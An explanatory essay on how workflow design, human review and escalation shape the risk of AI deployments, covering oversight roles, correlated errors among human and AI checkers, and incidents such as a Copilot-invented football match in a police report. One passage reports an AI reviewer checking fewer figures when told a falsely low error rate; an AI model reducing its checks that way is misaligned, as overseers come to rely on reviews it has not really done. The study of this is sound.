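# How workflow design, human checks and incident escalation shape the risk of AI deployments

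## What an AI deployment consists of besides the model

An AI deployment is a model in use, together with the people, software, permissions and procedures around it. A bank, a hospital and a tax office can license the same language model and face quite different risks, because they differ in who reads the output, what software acts on it and how soon anyone hears of a mistake. Research on these surroundings draws on older studies of industrial accidents and automation, bank supervisors' rules for statistical models, and newer work on human oversight of AI. The practical question is how much harm an organisation can prevent by changing the surroundings without changing the model.

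In an invented but ordinary case, a public agency that pays housing benefit uses a language model to draft replies to claimants. A claimant writes that their working hours have fallen and asks whether the payment will go up. The agency's software matches the letter to a case file and fetches the rules and income records that seem relevant. The model writes a draft reply and, in a separate field, proposes a new payment amount. A caseworker reads both, edits or rejects them, and presses a button. The reply goes out by post, and the payments system applies the new amount from the following month. A claimant who thinks the answer is wrong can complain, and another team reads the complaint.

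Harm can get through at any of those steps. The matching software may attach the letter to the file of someone with the same name, so that the model writes a faultless reply about the wrong person's circumstances. The search may return last year's rates. The model may misread a rule or make one up. A caseworker with sixty drafts to clear before lunch may approve one without opening the income record. The payments system will accept an amount ten times too large if nobody has set a limit. A complaint may then wait three months in a queue while other people receive letters with the same mistake. But each step can also stop harm. For example, the software can match on date of birth as well as name, the table of rates can have an expiry date, and a complaints clerk can be able to see that forty letters contain the same wrong sentence.

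The workflow is the sequence of steps from the claimant's letter, through the model's output, to the changed payment. A misread rule is a model error, meaning an output that is wrong or unsuitable for the task the model was given. The mismatched file is a fault elsewhere in the workflow, since the model did the task it received from the agency's software. A harm counts as a process failure if a feasible change to the workflow would have prevented it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the agency, the model's estimate of the claimant's entitlement is a prediction, the proposed amount is a recommendation, the caseworker's click is a decision and the payment run is the execution. If the agency began to count drafts as approved when nobody objected within a day, most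 recommendations would become decisions without anyone actively approving them, even though the model had not changed.

A control is any measure that prevents, limits or reverses harm, whether or not a person operates it. The ceiling on payments and the claimant's right to complain are both controls. Human review is a control in which someone examines an output or a proposed action and can change or stop it. A caseworker who first sees the letter after it has gone out may help to repair the damage, but has not reviewed the letter in this sense. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) instead reserves "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation, and uses "oversight" for governance and for examination afterwards. The broader definition of control lets an organisation list a spending cap, a caseworker and a refund procedure together and compare what each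 prevents and costs.

An incident is an event in which a deployment caused harm or came close to it. The definition includes near misses because they provide much the same information as losses. If a caseworker happens to notice a payment ten times too large before it goes out, the agency still has reason to ask why the payments system would have accepted it. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, knowledge or means to act, inside or outside the organisation. For example, a clerk who spots the same wrong sentence in forty letters probably cannot switch off the drafting tool and has to reach a manager who can. The manager may then need help from the company that supplied the model.

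### Where a human overseer can stand

The agency's caseworker is an approver, who must agree to each letter before it goes out. The agency could instead use a monitor, who watches letters go out and can stop them but doesn't have to approve each one. Or it could use an analyst, who looks at results in aggregate, for instance by reading a random sample of letters every month and comparing outcomes between regions.

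The established terms for approvers and monitors are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used both in a framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses or executes it, while a human on the loop actively monitors and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A monitor who has a stop button but sees the screen an hour late lacks that practical ability.

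People in these positions catch different errors. An approver can catch a wrong letter before it reaches the claimant, but is unlikely to notice that the tool turns down part-time workers slightly too often, because no single letter shows it. An analyst can find that pattern, but only after many letters have gone out. A monitor may be able to cut short a run of bad letters, but usually not before the first few have gone out. An organisation that can afford it therefore has reason to fill more than one position.

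*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends something like this. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what human oversight of AI is. The framework groups approvers and monitors under "real-time oversight" and calls work on aggregate results "systemic oversight". It adds "compliance oversight", in which someone enforces the law or a contract. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to require that a model be retrained.

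The seminar's working definition describes human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a particular task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that the risks call for it. They may have technical support, and organisations often divide the work among several people. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

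"Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the role and trained someone for it, so a caseworker who happens to notice an error while looking for something else does not count. Under the outcome standard, which is stricter still, having a caseworker in the workflow counts only if claimants suffer fewer or smaller harms as a result. Gaube and colleagues list three ways to meet it, in rising order of difficulty: the person can take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, detect and override errors, or correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone so reliably that the pair does better than either would separately. The last is so demanding because an overseer can also do harm by changing sound drafts.

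This standard is hard to apply because the agency would need some estimate of the harm its claimants would have suffered without the caseworker. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, before such estimates are available. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* objects that such rules rest on a belief that oversight makes it possible to regulate AI, and that this belief comes "without evidence" and without clear requirements. Gaube and colleagues support the Act's aim but share part of the worry. They warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so.

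Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in command of their own conduct (a fatigued overseer is not) and want to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues then ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was their own impression, since the workshops were meant to guide the design of better screens, not to measure how many grading errors people catch. The participants had the sample solutions and every formal right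 to object, but they lacked a workable way to use them.

### Older ideas about automation and accidents

Engineers knew long before language models that a person working alongside an automatic system may be badly placed to help. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are often the hard tasks, and operators have less practice for them because the machine now handles the easy cases that maintained their skills. The same could happen at the benefits agency. If the model handles routine letters well, caseworkers will spend their effort on the unusual ones, and in a few years some of them will never have written a routine letter unaided.

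Bainbridge was more pessimistic about monitoring. She argued that companies install a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person monitoring it can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She also cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to a caseworker reading letters, who has more to do than an operator watching a steady dial, but the caseworker still has the problem of checking a system bought for its superior judgement.

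The American sociologist Charles Perrow traced accidents to the structure of a system rather than to the people who run it. He argued in 1984 that some systems combine complex interactions, which nobody can fully foresee, with tight coupling, which means that one step follows another with little room for anyone to step in. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in such systems, however careful the staff. A benefits office is probably not complex enough to qualify, but it can choose how tightly to couple its steps. For example, it can hold a new payment amount for two days before it takes effect, which gives a clerk time to find a mistake but also delays the change for claimants whose new amount is correct.

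The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to a stack of cheese slices. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes momentarily line up. This explains why well-defended organisations have few accidents, and it supports adding defences, though less strongly when the defences share a flaw. If the caseworker and the monthly auditor both consult the same out-of-date table of rates, they can both miss the same error. Any risk estimate that combines model errors and checks therefore has to allow for checks that fail together.

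In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson wanted explanations of accidents that go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational structures. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an essay on her work, quotes her central claim that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" on behaviour that affects safety, at any level and in both development and operation. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told the trade magazine Control, which reported her view that industry relies too heavily on redundancy, or adding back-ups in case a component fails.

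The benefits agency could easily have the kind of accident Leveson describes. Suppose the model drafts a letter in the morning with the correct amount, and a caseworker checks it properly at eleven. At noon the payments system loads its scheduled new rates, and at five the caseworker has the letter posted with an amount that is now wrong. Every component met its specification, so an investigator would have trouble finding a failed layer. In Leveson's terms, nobody enforced the constraint that the amount in the letter must equal the amount the agency will pay. Software could compare the two amounts at the moment of posting, which would help more than having a second caseworker check the letter at eleven. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* extends Leveson's criticism to the standard tools of safety engineering, most of which are 50 to 70 years old. In her view, their assumptions about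 what causes accidents are no longer complete for systems that depend heavily on computers.

### A sound model, badly used

Bank supervisors reached a related conclusion through credit scores and valuation formulas. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on "model risk", generally known as SR 11-7. In its letter, the Federal Reserve asked banks to manage the consequences of decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives two main reasons why model risk arises. A model may contain fundamental errors and produce inaccurate outputs, or a bank may use it wrongly. According to the guidance, even a sound model with accurate outputs "may exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". A bank can misapply a model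 by deliberately using it for a new product, or without noticing, when markets or customers change and the model stays the same.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a revision, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the sentence about sound models almost word for word. Its definition of model risk no longer mentions misuse and now covers adverse financial consequences "associated with models". The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the ground that both are novel and changing quickly. The revision would therefore not cover a bank's equivalent of the benefits agency's drafting tool. The OCC said in April, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned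 to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

The OCC's November framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), suggests that banks may classify risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the system is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The framework places no binding requirements on banks, as Morrison Foerster note. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name, following an executive order, for what US law calls artificial intelligence, at any level of capability. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency could add more risk by letting the payments system accept proposed amounts without a caseworker than by replacing its model with a more advanced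 one.

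## How model errors and checks combine into risk

A simple formula for the harm to expect from a deployment multiplies five numbers:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors that checks miss × share acted on before correction × average harm

Suppose the housing benefit agency serves a whole country and its model drafts 10,000 letters a day. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, there are 200 wrong drafts a day. If caseworkers catch 70% of them, the other 60 are sent. Suppose half of those 60 letters lead to a wrong payment before anyone corrects them, and a wrong payment does £80 of harm on average. The expected harm is then 60 × 0.5 × £80, or £2,400 a day. If no caseworkers checked the drafts, it would be £8,000. These are averages over many days, and any one day can be much better or worse.

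Each term in the calculation relies on assumptions. Multiplying by the number of outputs assumes that the ten-thousandth letter of the day is as likely to be wrong, and to get past a caseworker, as the first. The error rate is an average over a mix of cases, so a new rule about student tenants could double it overnight. It also excludes faults elsewhere in the workflow, such as a letter attached to the wrong file, which need a separate calculation. Treating the missed share as fixed assumes that caseworkers catch the same fraction of errors regardless of their workload or the number of errors. The share acted on depends on whether the agency discovers mistakes before it pays, so a two-day hold on new payments lowers it without any change to the model or the caseworkers. Using average harm puts all harms on one scale, so that an eviction equals some number of late payments. It also assumes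 that the errors caseworkers miss are no more serious than the ones they catch.

If the agency buys a better model that errs on only 1% of letters, it will make 100 errors, and 30 would escape at the old catch rate. But caseworkers who seldom find errors may relax. If they catch only 35%, 65 errors escape, five more than with the old model. Halving the error rate helps here only if the catch rate stays above 40%. Higher volume can also cancel an improvement. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI-assisted development triples the applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

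Caseworkers who check less carefully when a model improves are not necessarily lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. A worker who weighs that minute against the time a missed error would take later stops once the remaining risk falls to a threshold that does not depend on the model's quality. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if missed, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the model's error rate at the agency fell from 2% of drafts to 1%, about 85 letters a day would still go out wrong. The catch rate would fall from 58% to 15%, and checking time from about four minutes a letter to 50 seconds.

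Lijo assumes that the worker knows the true error rate and cares about costs that fall on somebody else, and these are strong assumptions. A worker who overestimates the model will check less and miss more errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with company filings. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment, found that recruiters with better AI assessed job applications less accurately than recruiters with worse AI. An employer could try to pay workers to stay vigilant, but the Wharton professor Gérard Cachon warns in the school's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price "can get quite high,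 especially as AI gets even better".

### Two checks in series

The agency might instead add a second caseworker, who also catches 70% of errors when working alone. If the two miss errors independently, the second misses 30% of the 60 that reach them, and 18 of the original 200 escape. If both miss the same hard letters, the second check finds nothing new and all 60 escape. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, then

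share both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two 70% checks this comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so every 0.1 of correlation lets through about four more of the 200 errors. The result can never exceed the miss rate of the better check. It can be as low as zero here, if the second caseworker happens to be good at exactly the letters the first finds hard.

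Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available language models judge whether claims were true, and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.25. If the misses of the agency's two checks were correlated to the same degree, 28 or 29 errors would get past both. The second caseworker, who catches 70% of errors when tested alone, would catch only a little over half of the errors the first missed. An organisation that adds a second check should therefore test it on errors the first has missed.

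Two people checking the same case can miss the same error for ordinary reasons. They may rely on the same table of rates, or share a screen that shows the model's summary of the claimant's letter instead of the letter, so neither can notice a sentence the summary left out. The second checker may also trust the first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a reliable robot had apparently inspected and marked. When the robot missed five defects, the students who followed it found 3.3 of them on average, against 4.2 for those working alone. The students who followed the robot had uncovered almost all of each board, so they were probably looking less attentively, not skipping areas.

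Hiding the first verdict can help keep checks independent. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, pairs searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, and the second person could not see the first one's marks. The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with about 73% expected if the two members had kept their individual detection rates and been completely independent. In another experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. They still found about as many unmarked targets as people working alone, so Cymek found no clear advantage for either arrangement. The case for hiding the verdict is probably stronger when the second person is busy, since an earlier study in which people did three tasks at once found a large drop in checking.

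AI models that check one another have more in common than two caseworkers do, because developers train them on similar material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Even so, nine matching verdicts justified much less confidence than multiplying the models' individual error rates would suggest.

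Buying the second model from a different developer may not do much to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they read the models' judgements from internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the same activity another way. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a larger gain. One review by the model that had written the material and one by another developer's model caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer. An agency choosing a second AI check would do well to consider its accuracy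 before considering who made it.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Checks also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the real ones when the target is rare. Suppose the agency runs software over 10,000 incoming letters to find threats against its staff, and 10 of the letters contain a genuine threat. The software flags 95% of real threats and 1% of harmless letters, so it will raise about 9.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Fewer than one alert in eleven is real, even though a supplier could fairly advertise the tool as 95% sensitive with a 1% false alarm rate.

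Better sensitivity would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real, because a perfect detector would find only half a threat more on average. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be real. How common the target is matters just as much. Cymek reports three to five cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer. At four per 1,000, a tool with the original sensitivity and false alarm rate would raise 38 true alerts and about 100 false ones per 10,000 cases, so more than one alert in four would be real.

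The agency's security officer will soon learn that most alerts are false and may begin to dismiss them quickly, so false alarms can lower the catch rate at the next step. Even without alerts, people miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, as Cymek notes from earlier research. The same arithmetic applies to caseworkers reviewing drafts. As the model improves and errors become rarer, a growing share of caseworkers' changes will be to letters that were already right.

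### Harm that checks add

A full calculation must therefore include the damage and delay that review causes. Suppose that caseworkers introduce errors into 0.5% of correct drafts, that each of these errors does as much harm as a model error they miss, and that waiting for review costs each claimant 10p on average. The table applies these invented figures to both models and again assumes that half of all wrong letters lead to £80 of harm.

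| Model and review | Model errors sent | Good letters spoiled | Cost of delay | Expected harm per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% errors, no review | 200 | 0 | £0 | £8,000 |
| 2% errors, 70% caught | 60 | 49 | £1,000 | £5,360 |
| 1% errors, no review | 100 | 0 | £0 | £4,000 |
| 1% errors, 35% caught | 65 | 49.5 | £1,000 | £5,580 |

Review is clearly worth having with the weaker model, but with the better one it does more harm than it prevents. It would still do slightly more harm than it prevents if the caseworkers kept catching 70% of errors, when the total would be £4,180. But if they also spoiled half as many good letters, review would be worth having again. The agency therefore needs to know how often its caseworkers make a good letter worse, as well as how many errors they catch.

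People sometimes override AI when they should not. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which about 1,500 people judged whether factual statements were true after seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants were less accurate than if they had simply followed it. When the system was completely unsure, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed it. The best design let the system decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. The researchers predicted that this design would be 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.5% when people saw the estimate and decided every case themselves.

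That gain is modest, and it came with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a frontier model of mid-2026, the best mixed design would still send some cases to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. But accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, so a benefits agency might reasonably keep people involved in cases where the model is confident if a few of the mistakes they catch would otherwise have made someone lose their home.

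### When the terms depend on one another

The main objection to the formula is that its terms are neither constant nor independent. Risk analysts had the same argument about a similar formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, which the US Department of Homeland Security used in planning against terrorism. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula does not adjust for correlations among its components. The National Research Council agreed in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that analysts cannot simply multiply terms that depend on one another. Attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequences are both high, and they change their plans when defenders strengthen a target.

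The agency's expected harm can exceed the formula's estimate even without an attacker. Suppose that 180 of its 200 daily errors would each do £10 of harm and the other 20, which involve complicated tenancies, would each do £710. The average is still £80. If the caseworkers catch 70% overall but miss all 20 serious errors, the expected harm is £7,300 a day. If they catch all 20 and miss 60 minor ones, it is £300. The formula gives £2,400 in both cases.

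The formula can also lead to the wrong choice of check. A specialist who stops only half of all errors, but every serious one, would leave £500 of harm. The formula would estimate £4,000 and rank the specialist below the caseworkers, who let £7,300 through. Brown and Cox (2011) made the same criticism of the terrorism formula in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, arguing that omitted correlations can reverse its rankings. They rejected the common defence that all models are wrong but some are useful, saying that nobody had shown this one to be useful.

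The National Research Council was less critical of the underlying framework, which it found generally appropriate for "decomposing risk and organizing information". But it judged that, outside natural disasters, the department's methods were not yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. For AI deployments, it seems sensible for an organisation to put little trust in a single total in a risk register, but to use the separate terms to work out what it needs to measure and where to look for trouble.

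One remedy is to calculate risk separately for each group of cases. If the agency gives complicated tenancies their own error rate, catch rate and average harm, most of the dependence in the example disappears. The agency can also use the formula to find break-even points and limits before it knows how its caseworkers will react. For example, it can work out that its better model needs a catch rate above 40% to reduce the number of uncaught errors, or that two checks that each catch 70% of errors will together miss at most 60.

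It is also useful for comparing changes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance, varied one term at a time. When the share of detectable errors that AI flagged rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target rose from 17 to 21. An equal increase in the share of flagged errors that human reviewers corrected had the same effect. Adding ordinary review of cases the AI had not flagged helped more than either change, and 25 jurisdictions reached the target even when the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors. Because the simulation holds the other terms fixed, it cannot show whether reviewers would become less careful as the AI improved. Comparing models by error rate alone would be even worse. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed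 people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability.

When one term clearly changes with another, an organisation can measure how it changes and use that measurement instead of a constant. Agarwal and colleagues did this by recording how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. They then predicted the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work and tested all five on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The test used the same task two months later, so the experiment does not show whether such measurements stay valid after people have worked with a system for a year.

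## How people and systems use the output

Two terms in the formula for expected harm, the share of errors acted on before correction and the average harm, depend mostly on what people and software do with the model's output. Suppose a claimant writes to the housing benefit agency about a job interview on 3 March, and the model writes, "The claimant started full-time work on 3 March." The agency could use this false sentence as a draft, advice, a default, an automatic decision or evidence.

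A draft has no effect until a person adopts it. The caseworker sees the sentence in a proposed reply, next to the claimant's letter, and can delete it in a few seconds. If the caseworker misses it, the claimant receives a puzzling letter and can ring the agency before anyone changes the payment.

Advice is information that a person uses to make a decision. Here the sentence appears in a case summary, which a caseworker reads to decide whether the payment should continue. If the caseworker believes the sentence, they will stop the payment. The mistake is easier to overlook than in a draft because the caseworker is thinking about the payment, not the summary's wording.

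A default is a result that takes effect unless someone changes it. For example, the agency might write to claimants that their payments will end in 14 days unless they object. If the agency wrongly decides to end payments to 100 claimants, and 60 of them don't reply in time because they are in hospital, have moved or cannot understand the letter, those 60 will lose their payments even though they had the right to object.

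With an automatic decision, software acts on the output before anyone has looked at it. If it stops a claimant's payment overnight, the claimant may find out only when their rent payment fails. An appeal may restore the money some weeks later, but the claimant may have permanently lost their tenancy by then.

People treat a model's sentence as evidence when they do not know that a model wrote it. For example, a model writes in a claimant's file that, according to agency records, the claimant started full-time work on 3 March. A month later, a fraud investigator reads the entry without knowing its source, assumes the claimant hid a job, and tries to find out why. If the local council has copied the entry, correcting the agency's file will not change the council's copy.

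Drafts and advice cause harm only if a caseworker acts on them, whereas a default causes harm unless someone steps in. After an automatic decision, people can only repair the damage. Output from any of these uses can later become evidence. For example, a caseworker may delete the sentence from a letter but leave it in the case summary, where the investigator will find it.

The way an output is used can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. If it leads a caseworker to approve every draft unread, the drafts become automatic decisions in practice, even though the agency's procedures still call them drafts. To know its risks, an organisation therefore has to follow outputs to their last readers and cannot rely on the tool's stated purpose.

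### How an output gains authority

Outputs often become more convincing as they pass between people and systems, even when nobody adds evidence. Suppose a model writes that a claimant "appears to have started work on 3 March, but the letter is ambiguous". The caseworker shortens this to "possibly started work 3 March" in a note. The payments system's field for the start of employment accepts only a date, so a clerk enters 3 March. The fraud team's software copies the date into a referral form. Each step is sensible, but the investigator receives a definite date under the agency's name.

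The origin of a claim is lost just as easily, because copying a sentence into another document does not copy its source. Sometimes even the first user does not know the origin. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* cites Google, which now puts AI-written overviews among its search results, and Microsoft, which has built its Copilot assistant into the Edge browser to summarise pages. Staff can honestly report that a fact came from an internet search when a language model wrote it.

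Readers also tend to assume that someone before them has checked for mistakes. This is often reasonable, because a manager who rechecked every date would have little time for other work. But the caseworker and the manager may each be relying on the other to catch mistakes, which then get through even though both have signed the file.

Repetition can also look like confirmation. An investigator who finds the same date in the case note, the referral form and a letter to the council may think that three sources agree, when all three documents depend on the same model-generated sentence. The agency could reduce this risk by storing the sentence with a link to the claimant's letter and a record of whether anyone had compared the two. Later readers could then check the sentence against the letter, though they might not do so.

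### An invented football match in a police report

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv without visiting supporters. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others discuss the safety of events, had decided to exclude them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In a written report to the group, the police cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place, and the false reference came from Copilot.

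Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, traced the error in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September an intelligence manager asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, and emailed the answer to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan, who noted it in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager also reported it to the first "gold" meeting, which dealt with strategy. The match then appeared as police evidence in the report dated 23 October to the safety advisory group, a group of outside officials.

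By then even the head of the force was unclear about its origin. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Guildford told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He learned of the Copilot search three days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" because MPs had asked him specifically about AI in December.

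Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported the findings of the national police inspectorate, which he then led. The force had a dedicated structure for checking intelligence, but some of the information in the October report did not pass through it, and the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing the report. The chair of the safety advisory group had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The committee thought the group should still have challenged the police, because the events at issue were largely a matter of public record.

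The invented match probably influenced the ban less than the publicity suggests. On 16 October, the group decided to exclude the visiting supporters. It received the report for a meeting on 24 October to consider the matter afresh. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefings before the decision did not include the match, but he added that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose what to recommend.

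Other material from Copilot may have mattered more. The police had changed their minds about admitting the visitors because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It found that a letter the police sent to the group on 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained some AI-derived information. According to the letter, people had been "thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

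A better model would have kept out the West Ham match and some of the claims about Amsterdam, but probably not the statement that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Ajax match. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the West Midlands force only as the number deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. The force's own records put the Amsterdam figure at about 2,000, and Guildford described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption". AI seems to have played no part in the mistake over the 5,000 figure. Cooke also found confirmation bias in the force's assessment, meaning that officers too readily accepted material that fitted their view of the Maccabi supporters. More accurate searches would have given them less false material to accept, but would not have removed the bias.

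Using the same answer more carefully would have taken little effort. If the intelligence manager had treated it as a lead, a glance at West Ham's past fixtures would have shown that the match never happened. If the email had described the match as an unchecked result from Copilot, and the tactical plan had kept that description, several later readers would have had a reason to look it up. Neither step would necessarily have prevented the ban. In the committee's view, the safety advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. But the group could then have reconsidered its decision without the false match among the evidence.

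According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report recommends guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the results. The inspectorate also wants chief constables to introduce quality checks for intelligence that staff prepare with AI. These checks seem more dependable than declarations, which rely on the person who used the tool to disclose it. People have an obvious reason not to declare unauthorised use, and the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said in August 2026 that it was examining an allegation that a staff member obtained inaccurate information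 from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Court orders issued from early drafts

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Both judges said in October, after questions from Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley, that their courts had issued AI-assisted drafts as decisions.

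A law school intern for Judge Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT, without permission and without telling anyone, to research an opinion in a securities case against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix (Neals, 2025). Every draft in Neals's chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but on 30 June the court mistakenly published an early draft before any review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion contained inaccurate quotations from the defendants, quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and claims that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. Neals withdrew it on 23 July, the day after the defendants' lawyers wrote to point out the mistakes.

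According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the plaintiffs in a separate securities case had also cited the opinion as additional authority. After opponents told them of the errors, their lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. They had far more reason to trust the text than most readers of AI output have, because it reached them as a federal judge's opinion. An intern's research had become a draft, then a ruling and then a citation in another lawsuit, gaining authority at each step although nobody had checked it.

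Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as what Wingate called a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public documents from the case. The order misquoted state law, named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, and referred to four people who did not appear in it. Here too, the court had published an early draft without the usual review. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for a correction, and at first described the errors as clerical. In October he said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight".

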